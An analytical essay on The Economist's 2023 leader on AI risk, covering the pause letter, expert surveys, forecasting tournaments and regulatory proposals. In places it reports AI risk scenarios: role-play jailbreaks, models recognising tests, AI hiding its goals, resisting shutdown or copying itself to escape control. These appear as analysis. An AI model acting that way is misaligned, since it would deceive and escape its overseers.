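# The Economist's April 2023 cover leader on how to worry wisely about AI

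## What The Economist published in April 2023, and why

"How to worry wisely about AI" is an editorial on artificial intelligence (AI) that the London weekly The Economist (April 2023) published in its April 22nd issue. It led a group of articles, most of them about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best known at the time was the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A month earlier, an open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. The Economist called a pause unenforceable and an over-reaction. It accepted that AI might conceivably cause human extinction but thought the scenarios involved a great deal of guesswork. It saw bias, privacy and intellectual property as more ordinary reasons to regulate AI. It wanted governments to make firms disclose how they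 train, run and monitor their systems, and to send in inspectors.

### An editorial without an author

British journalists call an editorial that states the paper's own view a leader. Many papers leave their leaders unsigned. The Economist, a magazine that calls itself a newspaper, leaves nearly everything in print unsigned, apart from special reports and the farewell editorials of retiring editors. The Economist traces the practice to James Wilson, who founded the paper in 1843 and wrote almost all of the first few issues alone, using "we" so that it seemed to have several writers. Anonymity now lets many journalists write in one voice. Staff debate the leaders at weekly meetings open to the whole editorial department, and editors sometimes rework a draft heavily.

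This is why it is fair to judge a leader, unlike a guest column, against what the paper published years earlier or later. Some people in the meeting may still have disagreed with it. In February 2026, Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* still described a paper with no bylines and a single voice. Journalists are named in audio, however. On a companion podcast, The Economist's *How worrying is generative AI?*, Abby Bertics and Arjun Ramani explained the models and their risks, and Tom Standage, the deputy editor, discussed regulation. Their appearance is only a hint about who worked on the issue.

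The paper also had a tie to the AI industry. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had joined the board of The Economist's parent company in 2019. *How AI can revolutionise science*, an Economist newsletter from September 2023, still listed him as a member. The leader does not mention him. The board runs the business, while separate trustees must approve the choice of editor, and there is no sign that Suleyman was involved in the leader.

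### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI, an American startup, released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the leader, a million people had used it within a week and 100m within two months. They were soon using it to write school essays and wedding speeches. Microsoft built the technology into its search engine, Bing, and rival firms released their own chatbots. Some of the results were strange, such as when Bing's chatbot suggested that a journalist leave his wife.

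In March 2023 OpenAI followed with GPT-4, a stronger model that scored in the 90th percentile on the American Uniform Bar Examination. Its slightly smaller predecessor, GPT-3.5, had failed the exam.

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter, dated March 22nd, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as Fortune (2023) reported. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Other work on AI could continue, as could the use of products already on the market.

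Staff at the institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several other organisations. Bengio and Russell both signed it, as did Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak of Apple, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Fortune counted more than 1,100 names on March 29th, when the letter became widely known, and the institute's page showed 31,810 in 2026.

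The early lists of signatories should be treated with some caution. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter had leaked on social media before its planned release, that pranksters or ill-wishers had added false names, and that some genuine signatories did not agree with everything in the letter. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of alarm than of support for a six-month pause.

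In its summary of the week's business news, The Economist (2023) reported that Musk planned a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT and had set up a company, x.ai, in Nevada. Its leader made the easy point, in brackets, that he had an interest in seeing competitors stop work. That was true, but it has no bearing on Bengio or Russell.

The leader opens with three of the letter's four questions, about automating all the jobs, non-human minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation. It omits the letter's first question, which was whether to let machines flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth". The omission makes the letter look rather more remote from everyday harms than it was.

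### The cover package

In a newsletter to subscribers that week, the writer admitted to being "fascinated and awed" by the new models and unsure whether to be excited or anxious. According to the newsletter, the issue aimed to help make sense of it all, which is why it contained so much explanation. The leader was on page 7, an essay on page 15 and three science articles from page 65. The contents page also listed reports on China's approach and on how businesses were experimenting. The Economist began publishing the articles online before the print date. The web addresses in a forum post, *The Economist feature articles on LLMs*, date two of the science articles to April 19th, and the address recorded by Carmona (2023) in *Technology and society. How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* dates the leader to April 20th.

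The leader was meant to reach a verdict. In it, The Economist asked what had made AI so much more capable, how scared people should be and what governments should do. It recommended that governments adopt something close to the European Union's planned law, but built on principles instead of elaborate categories.

**How the models work.** The Economist's explainer, *Large, creative AI models will transform lives and labour markets*, describes how a model processes a single prompt. Software first splits the text into tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, and gives each a number. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then places each token in a "meaning space", where words with similar meanings are close together. Its attention network identifies which words in the prompt are relevant to which others. The model then calculates how likely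 each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, not always the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished.

Training uses the same guessing game. The software hides the end of a passage, the model guesses it, and a formula turns the size of the error into a number called the loss. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, so that later guesses are better. The hidden text is the answer, so nobody needs to label anything by hand, which let OpenAI train GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text filtered from 45 terabytes.

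The explainer's most relevant section for the leader covers "emergent" abilities, which appear only once a model passes a certain size. Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, had counted 137 of them across different models. If useful skills can appear unexpectedly as models grow, so can harmful behaviour, and the explainer said it was hard to tell what might be lying dormant. It also gave reasons to expect limits to that growth.

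The article on risks starts from a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that machines would pursue strategies their programmers had not really wanted. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, meaning the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what its makers and users intend. The article also covers more familiar dangers, such as scams, false information and malware, and reports surveys of experts on the chance of catastrophe. Its most useful part is about remedies, because it explains the weakness of each one.

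In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters approve of, but raters disagree about what is appropriate. Testers can also attack a model before release to find its faults, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI had done this extensively with GPT-4, but users still found ways round its restrictions, for instance by telling it that it was playing a role in a fictional world. A second model can check the first one's output against written principles, but someone has to write them. Researchers can also try to work out how a model arrives at its output. They had made some progress on very small models, but the difficulty rises exponentially with size. Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to the group that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, added that models might come to recognise when someone was testing them.

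*Large language models' ability to generate text also lets them plan and reason* covered systems in which an LLM gives instructions to other software. HuggingGPT, from Zhejiang University and Microsoft, used ChatGPT to break a request into tasks and hand each to a suitable specialist model. Google's PaLM-E controlled a robot that could fetch a bag of rice chips from a drawer. Auto-GPT combined online resources to develop business ideas. Such systems, now called agents, were mostly demonstrations in April 2023. The article's dissenter was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considered LLMs in their then-current form "doomed" and their factual errors unfixable.

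The essay "How AI could change computing, culture and the course of history" ran without a byline. Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger who had long discussed such subjects with one of its writers, identified them as Ludwig Siegele, the European business editor, working closely with Oliver Morton, the briefings editor. They set extinction aside early and looked for precedents among technologies and ideas that changed the world without ending it.

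The web browser separated what users see from the program doing the work. LLMs may do away with both, since a request in plain English can already produce working code. The printing press is comparable because it lowered the cost of information, which the economic historian Bradford DeLong said had fallen by an order of magnitude only that once. Print let a private reader such as Montaigne own some 1,500 books, and an LLM could let a reader put questions to a whole library without opening a book. The Economist also saw a darker side, in fake websites and influence networks made to order.

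The comparison with psychoanalysis differs from the others and is the most interesting. Freud thought he had shown people that they were not masters even of their own minds. The linguist Emily Bender held that LLMs merely reproduce patterns of words. If she is right, much behaviour that seems essentially human requires no understanding, which would hurt human self-regard in the way Freud described. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thought the models' grasp of jokes and ambiguous phrases was hard to distinguish from knowing what things mean. On that view, researchers would have to look beneath the machine's surface, much as Freud looked beneath the conscious mind.

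The essay's argument depends partly on its choice of precedents. Siegele and Morton noted that fear of extinction by technology began with nuclear weapons, and suggested that it may have spread to computers through guilt by association. But the bomb was not one of their three comparisons, and the essay would have read very differently if it had been.

*The Economist* also listed a guest article with the series, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, in which Marcus and Reuel called for global governance of AI. It ran under By Invitation, the heading for outside contributors, so unlike the leader, it does not represent the paper's own view.

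### Two moods in one issue

The package contained two quite different attitudes to AI risk. Siegele and Morton found talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) "rather absurd" in the context of GPT-4 and similar models. The explainer, fifty pages further on, says that catastrophe had become easier to imagine, partly because cheap open versions were spreading. It ends with the warning that the capabilities of the biggest models "have outrun their creators' understanding and control".

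Both judgments can be true, since GPT-4 could be harmless to civilisation even if its makers had no reliable way of telling what a larger successor would do. But the essay is about the models of that spring and the explainer is about where they were heading, so how much a reader worries depends a good deal on which question seems the right one to ask. The leader drew on both. It repeated the point about capabilities outrunning understanding, as a fact that alarmed "others", but left out the words about control.

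The science pages are also not quite consistent about what an LLM is. The explainer describes it as "much more like an abacus than it is like a mind", while the article on planning describes it as a general-purpose reasoning engine.

### The same question in 2015

The headline reused a phrase from "The dawn of artificial intelligence", a leader The Economist ran in 2015 after warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and, again, Elon Musk. That leader said "the question is how to worry wisely", and its answer was to worry mostly about state surveillance and lost jobs. It said machines with superhuman minds and interests of their own were "a very long way off" and might prove impossible to build. It also doubted that there was much of a business in them, because a self-driving car would be less useful if it had its own ideas about where to go.

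The Economist still thought it prudent to prepare. It argued that people already use law and oversight to manage powerful entities whose interests differ from theirs, namely bureaucracies, markets and armies, and that AI systems should likewise be open to scrutiny. It also said there must be an off-switch, because designers cannot foresee every circumstance.

As late as June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence's new frontier* judged that the new general-purpose models were "more likely to complement humanity than usurp it".

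By April 2023 the facts behind the 2015 argument had changed. The earlier leader had described AI's abilities as "narrow and specific", and its main example was a Facebook program that recognised faces 97% of the time. Now one model could write code, summarise documents and pass a bar exam, and the largest technology firms were racing to sell it. The 2023 leader drops the claim that human-like AI was far off or impossible, and says only that the disaster scenarios require a leap from today's technology. It also drops the off-switch, although it does remark that people could deny a rogue AI energy, money and computing power. Disclosure rules and inspections, which a legislature could enact, take the off-switch's place.

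The Economist had become less worried about jobs. In 2015 it expected AI to push out "whole regiments of white-collar workers". By 2023 software could do some of those workers' tasks. The Economist could not rule out a sudden dislocation, but it saw no sign of one so far.

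## Near-term harms against extinction

The Economist was relatively calm about jobs because, it argued, new technology had so far created jobs to replace the ones it destroyed. A machine can usually do some tasks and not others, which increases demand for people who can do the rest. This argument holds only as long as there are tasks that machines can't do. The leader did not address what would happen to it if LLMs went on to take most white-collar tasks.

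There is no such record for extinction. Two camps were already arguing about which risks governments should address. One wanted them to give priority to the danger that AI might wipe out humanity, and the other wanted them to deal with the harm that existing software was doing. The Economist took a position between the two, arguing that the extinction scenarios "should not be dismissed" but were not the reason to regulate now.

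### The case for putting extinction first

The science article on risk opens with Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a trainee magician enchants a broom to fetch water for his master's bath, cannot stop it, and floods the room. Norbert Wiener used the fable in a 1960 essay to illustrate the alignment problem. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 version, an AI is told to make as many paperclips as it can. The instruction includes no stopping point, so the AI covers the Earth in paperclip factories and, without any malice, exterminates humanity along the way.

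Wiener's other point, about speed, matters more for policy. He wrote that people's understanding of their machines should grow in step with the machines' performance, because people react slowly, and a car may hit a wall before its driver can stop it. If he is right, it is dangerous to wait for clear evidence of danger. The Economist was willing to wait, writing that treaties might become appropriate "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk".

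Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, makes the argument without relying on the paperclips, which lead many readers to dismiss it as silly. He is a mathematician who says he mostly sympathizes with this camp. He argues first that a machine could be vastly better than people at whatever skills it takes to seize control, since evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search that is unlikely to have found the best possible design. Second, such a machine may arrive fairly soon. Third, its goals may be quite unlike human ones unless somebody makes sure otherwise. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence and gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them.

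In 2023 the weakest step in the argument was the timing. The science article reported that few researchers thought a threatening superintelligence was close. The most extreme scenarios seemed to need an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI automates AI research and keeps improving itself. The economist Matt Clancy had argued that this would require complete automation, because even if machines did 99% of the work, the people doing the last 1% would hold everything up. That is a good objection to a sudden takeover, but a much weaker one to a slower takeover.

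### The case for putting present harms first

Present harms such as biased systems, scams and breaches of privacy hurt particular people, and a regulator can look at what happened, find out who was responsible and later check whether a new rule helped. None of this is possible for a catastrophe that has not occurred. The science article reported that some researchers thought the true alignment problem was that AI firms, like polluting factories, profit from powerful models without paying for the damage of releasing them too early. This would be a problem even if superintelligence were impossible.

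Some in this camp also say that talk of extinction makes present harms worse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and other popular sources. On this view, warnings of extinction attract investment by advertising AI as all-powerful, put technology executives at the centre of the policy debate, and let firms and politicians discuss the future when they should be answering for present harms.

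Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this. Investment in AI had boomed, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Politicians had kept legislating on everyday harms, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that there might be some trade-offs, since removing bias from a dataset may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so other evidence is worth seeking.

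Häggström describes two early studies. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew during the rest of 2023, after the burst of publicity about extinction that spring. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety became more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems. Neither study settles the matter. Everything to do with AI grew in 2023, and AI ethics might have grown faster without the publicity about extinction. But the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms looks weak so far, and the case for dealing with those harms does not depend on it.

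### The leader's reasons for the middle

The Economist gave four reasons for not letting the risk of extinction drive policy. Experts were divided. The scenarios involved "a huge amount of guesswork" and a leap from today's technology. In many of them, an AI had unfettered access to energy, money and computing power. And experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field.

Any estimate of extinction risk involves guesswork, including an estimate close to zero. In April 2023 it was fair to object that extinction scenarios assumed a leap from current technology, though that objection was always going to weaken as the technology improved.

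Swoboda and colleagues discuss a version of the point about resources from Blake Richards and others, who argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would want to preserve them until the whole economy was automated. The usual reply is that a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money in financial markets or talk people into helping. Häggström likewise points out that a rogue AI without robots could still use humans.

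This reply assumes that the superintelligence already exists. Before it does, people can still decline to build a system or to connect it to anything important, so the leader was right that denying resources is possible. But somebody has to set up the controls and keep them working, and that is easier to do early. The Economist used the possibility of denying resources to argue for patience, but it seems to me at least as good a reason to act quickly.

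### The survey

As evidence that experts were divided, the leader cited a poll of machine-learning researchers. It correctly reported that 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, 25% put the chance at zero, and the median answer was 5%. According to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to answer.

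The leader also left out an assumption behind the survey's figures, which makes them look like a forecast about AI in general. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Under that assumption, the leader's argument about jobs would fail, because there would be no tasks left that only people could do. Respondents collectively gave an even chance that such machines would be possible by 2059.

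The 5% figure may be unreliable. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median was again 5%. It asked others for the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The discrepancy may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or the more detailed scenario may have sounded more plausible.

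AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023, and half the respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part, arguing in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid this by asking an open question about what one thing most worried researchers about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The final sample was large, at 4,260 researchers, but only 7.6% of those invited started the survey in the summer of 2024.

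O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a corrective to the focus on speculative risks. It is a good reason not to describe the whole field as terrified. But respondents had to rank their concerns, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may reasonably worry more about fraud. The two surveys are compatible, and The Economist's "experts are divided" is a decent summary of both.

### The tournament

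The claim that experts overstate risks came from a forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others. From June to October 2022, 169 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

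The science article cited a then-unpublished study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of AI leaving fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In the published results, as Hadshar sets them out with the organisers, the experts' median is 3%, from only 29 people, and the superforecasters' is still 0.38%, from 88. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* covered the finished study that July, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the 3% figure from it.

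The gap was nearer eightfold than tenfold, which hardly affects the argument. The word "overstate" is a larger problem. The science article had said that experts "may even be overstating" the risk, because people who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to study it and because experts may be less sensitive to differences between small probabilities. The leader turned this into a general tendency. But the tournament only showed that one group gave higher numbers than the other, which could be because the experts were too frightened or because they knew something the other group didn't.

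Some further evidence supports the leader's reading. The experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of those in the tournament had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. That looks rather like people seeking confirmation of what they already believed.

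Superforecasters, however, earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or to events many decades away. Their low figure also depended partly on when they expected human-level AI to arrive. In a follow-up questionnaire, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they had to assume that it would arrive by 2070.

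### What a small probability is worth

Even if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is correct, it does not follow that the risk is too small to matter. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, which is the number who would die multiplied by the probability. The figure is about 312 million at 3.9% and 240 million at the revised 3%. In most possible futures nobody dies this way, but a government that could cheaply remove a risk with 30 million expected deaths should do so.

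The superforecasters seem to have agreed. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when they divided an entire $50 billion budget at the end of the tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute got a similar reaction in a smaller project in the spring of 2023, when 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks trying to understand each other. The worried group's estimate of the risk moved from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Yet one sceptic thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. Both groups also thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what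 would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

However, choosing a policy requires knowing how much each measure would reduce the risk and what its drawbacks are, as well as how many deaths are expected. A rule that removed a hundredth of the superforecasters' risk would prevent about 300,000 expected deaths, but one that every laboratory evaded would prevent none and might delay the new medicines The Economist hoped for. The Economist rejected a pause partly because it thought one would be unenforceable. It could have accepted the whole calculation and still made that argument, but it could not have based its case on the risk being small.

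A more basic reply is that these probabilities are too unreliable to use in calculating expected deaths. The best evidence comes from a survey of the public by the tournament's organisers. According to comments on the institute's announcement, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. The same shift would turn 30 million expected deaths into 30. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, which is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that even a much weaker effect could still be large.

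The philosopher Huw Price answers this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which replies to the Nature editorial and does not mention The Economist's leader. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to set the risk aside, much as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude ceiling for an acceptable risk to the species. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times that ceiling.

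Price accepts that the probability estimates are rough. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and their managers still had to decide whether to launch. He also considers the objection that anyone could block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He thinks this is reasonable in general but irrelevant here, because the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This reply is the weakest part of his argument, since it relies on the estimates that the critic distrusts. Still, those estimates could be too low as well as much too high, and distrusting them does not justify setting the probability at zero.

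The leader is harder for Price to criticise than Nature was, because it did not call the worriers fearmongers and it suggested an international body to monitor the risk. Price's principle gives a reason to take extinction seriously, as The Economist said it did, but does not settle whether that means a pause, inspections or more research. Price and The Economist differ mainly over who must produce the evidence, which The Economist wanted from the people who were worried.

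### The premises by 2026

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which both kinds of forecaster made the same mistake.

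This evidence removes much of the reason for preferring the superforecasters on AI in particular, and the leader's remark about experts overstating risks depended on that preference. It does not show that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how much existential risk they saw.

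The cover package also contained a forecast that pointed towards slower progress. In its explainer, The Economist called the supply of training data the most important limit on better LLMs, and quoted a 2022 paper's forecast that high-quality text would run out soon, "likely before 2026". The models kept improving whether or not text ran short, as the Olympiad result shows. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was a better guide in the same article, where he said that the era of ever larger models was ending and that "We'll make them better in other ways."

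The disaster scenarios required a leap from current technology. Faster progress shortens that leap, but it does not show that a more capable AI would escape control. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change the minds of the sceptics in the 2023 project more readily than theory would. One of the best tests the two groups found was whether, by 2030, outside evaluators would report that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. A negative result would also reassure the worried group. If the result were positive, it would also count against the leader's point about resources, since it would be hard to deny computing power to an AI that could do both.

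## What regulation the leader asked for, and the alternatives

Evidence that an AI could copy itself and resist being shut down would be of little use unless somebody had the power to act on it. In the spring of 2023, proposals ranged from no new laws to a halt in training, and The Economist again chose something in between.

### The case for a pause

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that they should be more confident when the possible effects are bigger. It thought nobody had that confidence, because laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might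 have to limit the growth of computing power. The institute said that point had come.

During the pause, which the letter said should last at least six months, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was unlikely to be enough to meet such a high standard, because the science article in the cover package had described weaknesses in every known way of controlling a model. In September, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that work on more powerful models should stop until they could meet agreed standards, so in practice he wanted a pause with no fixed end.

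Yoshua Bengio made a more modest case in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He did not expect GPT-4 to become autonomous, and worried more about what people would do with it and its successors. Laws and regulators take time to set up, while ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer and given the less cautious ones an advantage. He suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for rules that would bind everyone equally. He thought the letter had little chance of persuading the technology giants to slow down.

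The Economist discussed only the pause, but the letter also asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute expanded on these requests in a policy brief that April. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists the brief's seven recommendations, the first of which is compulsory third-party auditing, similar to the inspections The Economist wanted. The Economist and the institute disagreed mainly about whether companies should keep training larger models while governments wrote the rules.

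### Could anyone have enforced it?

The Economist called a pause "unenforceable" and gave no reasons, but there are several. A laboratory that stops falls behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a general halt. A government can order only its own laboratories to stop. Outsiders can't easily see what a company is training, and nobody can be sure before training ends whether a model will be "more powerful than GPT-4".

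Tegmark's account of why the companies did not stop fits the first of these reasons. Many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, he told The Guardian, but "they were trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". He named none of them, and executives have an obvious motive to tell a campaigner that they share his concerns. Even on his account, a voluntary pause could not have worked. He had not expected it to, and considered the letter a success because it had made alarm about AI respectable.

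The letter's fallback was a government moratorium, however, and a race that no company can leave on its own is a good argument for one. The Future of Life Institute also answered the practical objections. It said that only a very small number of developers could train such models, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. Most researchers treated the amount of computation used in training as a good guide to a model's power, so a government could ban training runs above a threshold without testing any models. Advisers to the United Nations later developed this technical point in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). They argued that because computing power is measurable and few companies have enough of it, inspectors could verify, already or in the near future, how much a developer has and how it is allocated.

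The institute's historical precedent is weaker. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until the Asilomar conference of 1975 set rules for doing them safely. This shows that researchers can stop, but those biologists faced far less commercial pressure than Tegmark blamed for the failure of his own pause.

A six-month halt at a few companies, most of them American, was therefore probably technically feasible. The law was a bigger obstacle, since Congress would have had to grant the power within months. AI was much higher on the agenda in 2026, yet *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

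A long international pause is much harder. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reprints questions that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, put to advocates of such a pause. He asks what would have to be true before the pause could end, and who would decide. He also asks what would happen if America thought the conditions had been met and China did not, and whether America would have to stop its investors from funding laboratories in other countries or take away its researchers' passports.

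Campaigners have answered some of this. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by America and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Neither proposal has persuaded the two governments. The Economist's objection, though strong against a pause of this kind, is weak against a six-month pause at a few American companies. But the letter also demanded safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which pointed towards a long pause.

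### From no new rules to a licence

Britain proposed a "light-touch" approach that would apply existing regulations to AI without creating new rules or regulators. There is a good case for it. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal whatever tool a person uses, and a medical or financial regulator knows its own industry better than a new AI regulator would. Governments that legislate early may also regulate the wrong thing. The British government hoped its approach would attract investment and make the country an "AI superpower". America had taken a similar approach, although the Biden administration had begun to ask the public what a rulebook might contain.

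A single model can serve every industry, which creates a problem for regulators. A banking regulator can examine how a bank uses a chatbot, but it has no obvious authority over how a technology company trained it.

The EU's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk, from music recommendation to self-driving cars, and required more monitoring and disclosure as the risk rose. It banned some uses, such as subliminal advertising and remote biometrics, which includes recognising faces from a distance. Firms that broke the rules would pay fines. The same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or pick a suspect out of a crowd, so it makes sense to regulate the second use and leave the first unregulated. Some critics still found the law stifling.

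Others wanted governments to treat AI like medicines, with a dedicated regulator, strict testing and no release without approval. A regulator could then catch a fault before it hurt anyone. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. But a medicine trial measures whether the drug works for a stated purpose, and a general chatbot has no single purpose to test. Approval before release also does little about dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. CSIS, an American think-tank, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that OpenAI openly favoured licences for the most powerful models at the time.

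China already required firms to register AI products and undergo a security review before release. The Economist suspected that politics mattered more than safety, since a key requirement was that output reflect the "core value of socialism". China's example suggests that a government can review AI products before release, and that it can also use the review to decide what people may read.

### An international agency, and an objection to it

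In their guest article, Marcus and Reuel called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency for AI, with guidance from governments, companies, academics and the public. They counted 37 regulations mentioning AI that countries had passed in the previous year, with little co-ordination between them. The poor co-ordination left loopholes and could force companies to build a different model for each jurisdiction. The agency would work on policy and on technical tools, such as software for detecting misinformation. Existing software was better at generating misinformation than at detecting it, and companies might not find better detection profitable enough to develop.

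Marcus and Reuel offered two precedents without choosing between them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the right to inspect nuclear facilities. The International Civil Aviation Organisation has less authority, because its members make their own laws and it only advises them. Marcus also argued for a national or international agency at a Senate hearing in May 2023, and Sam Altman, sitting beside him, backed the idea (Taipei Times, 2023). That August, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which Reuel co-wrote, set out a version based on certifying whole jurisdictions.

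The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think-tank, thought the agency would endanger free speech. Marcus and Reuel had suggested that it could consider how to penalise spreading misinformation on a wide scale. In *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, the foundation worried that a ruler who wanted to silence critics could then cite a supposedly neutral body's judgment of what was false. It also rejected the comparison with nuclear inspection, arguing that the IAEA has limited and measurable goals, whereas countless people use generative AI for purposes that nobody can list in advance.

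The Chinese rule about socialist values makes the fear of censorship reasonable, but that fear concerns only one of the tasks that Marcus and Reuel suggested. An agency could develop auditing tools without ruling on what is true. The point about inspection holds for users but is much less convincing for developers. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants rather than everyone who uses their electricity, and only a few companies build the most powerful models.

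### What The Economist wanted instead

The Economist first rejected light-touch regulation, arguing that if AI was as important as cars, planes and medicines, it would need new rules, as they did. It called the EU's model "closest to the mark" but found the classification system "overwrought" and thought a law based on principles would be more flexible. Such a law sets a general duty, for example that a company must understand a system's risks before selling it, and leaves the details to whoever applies it.

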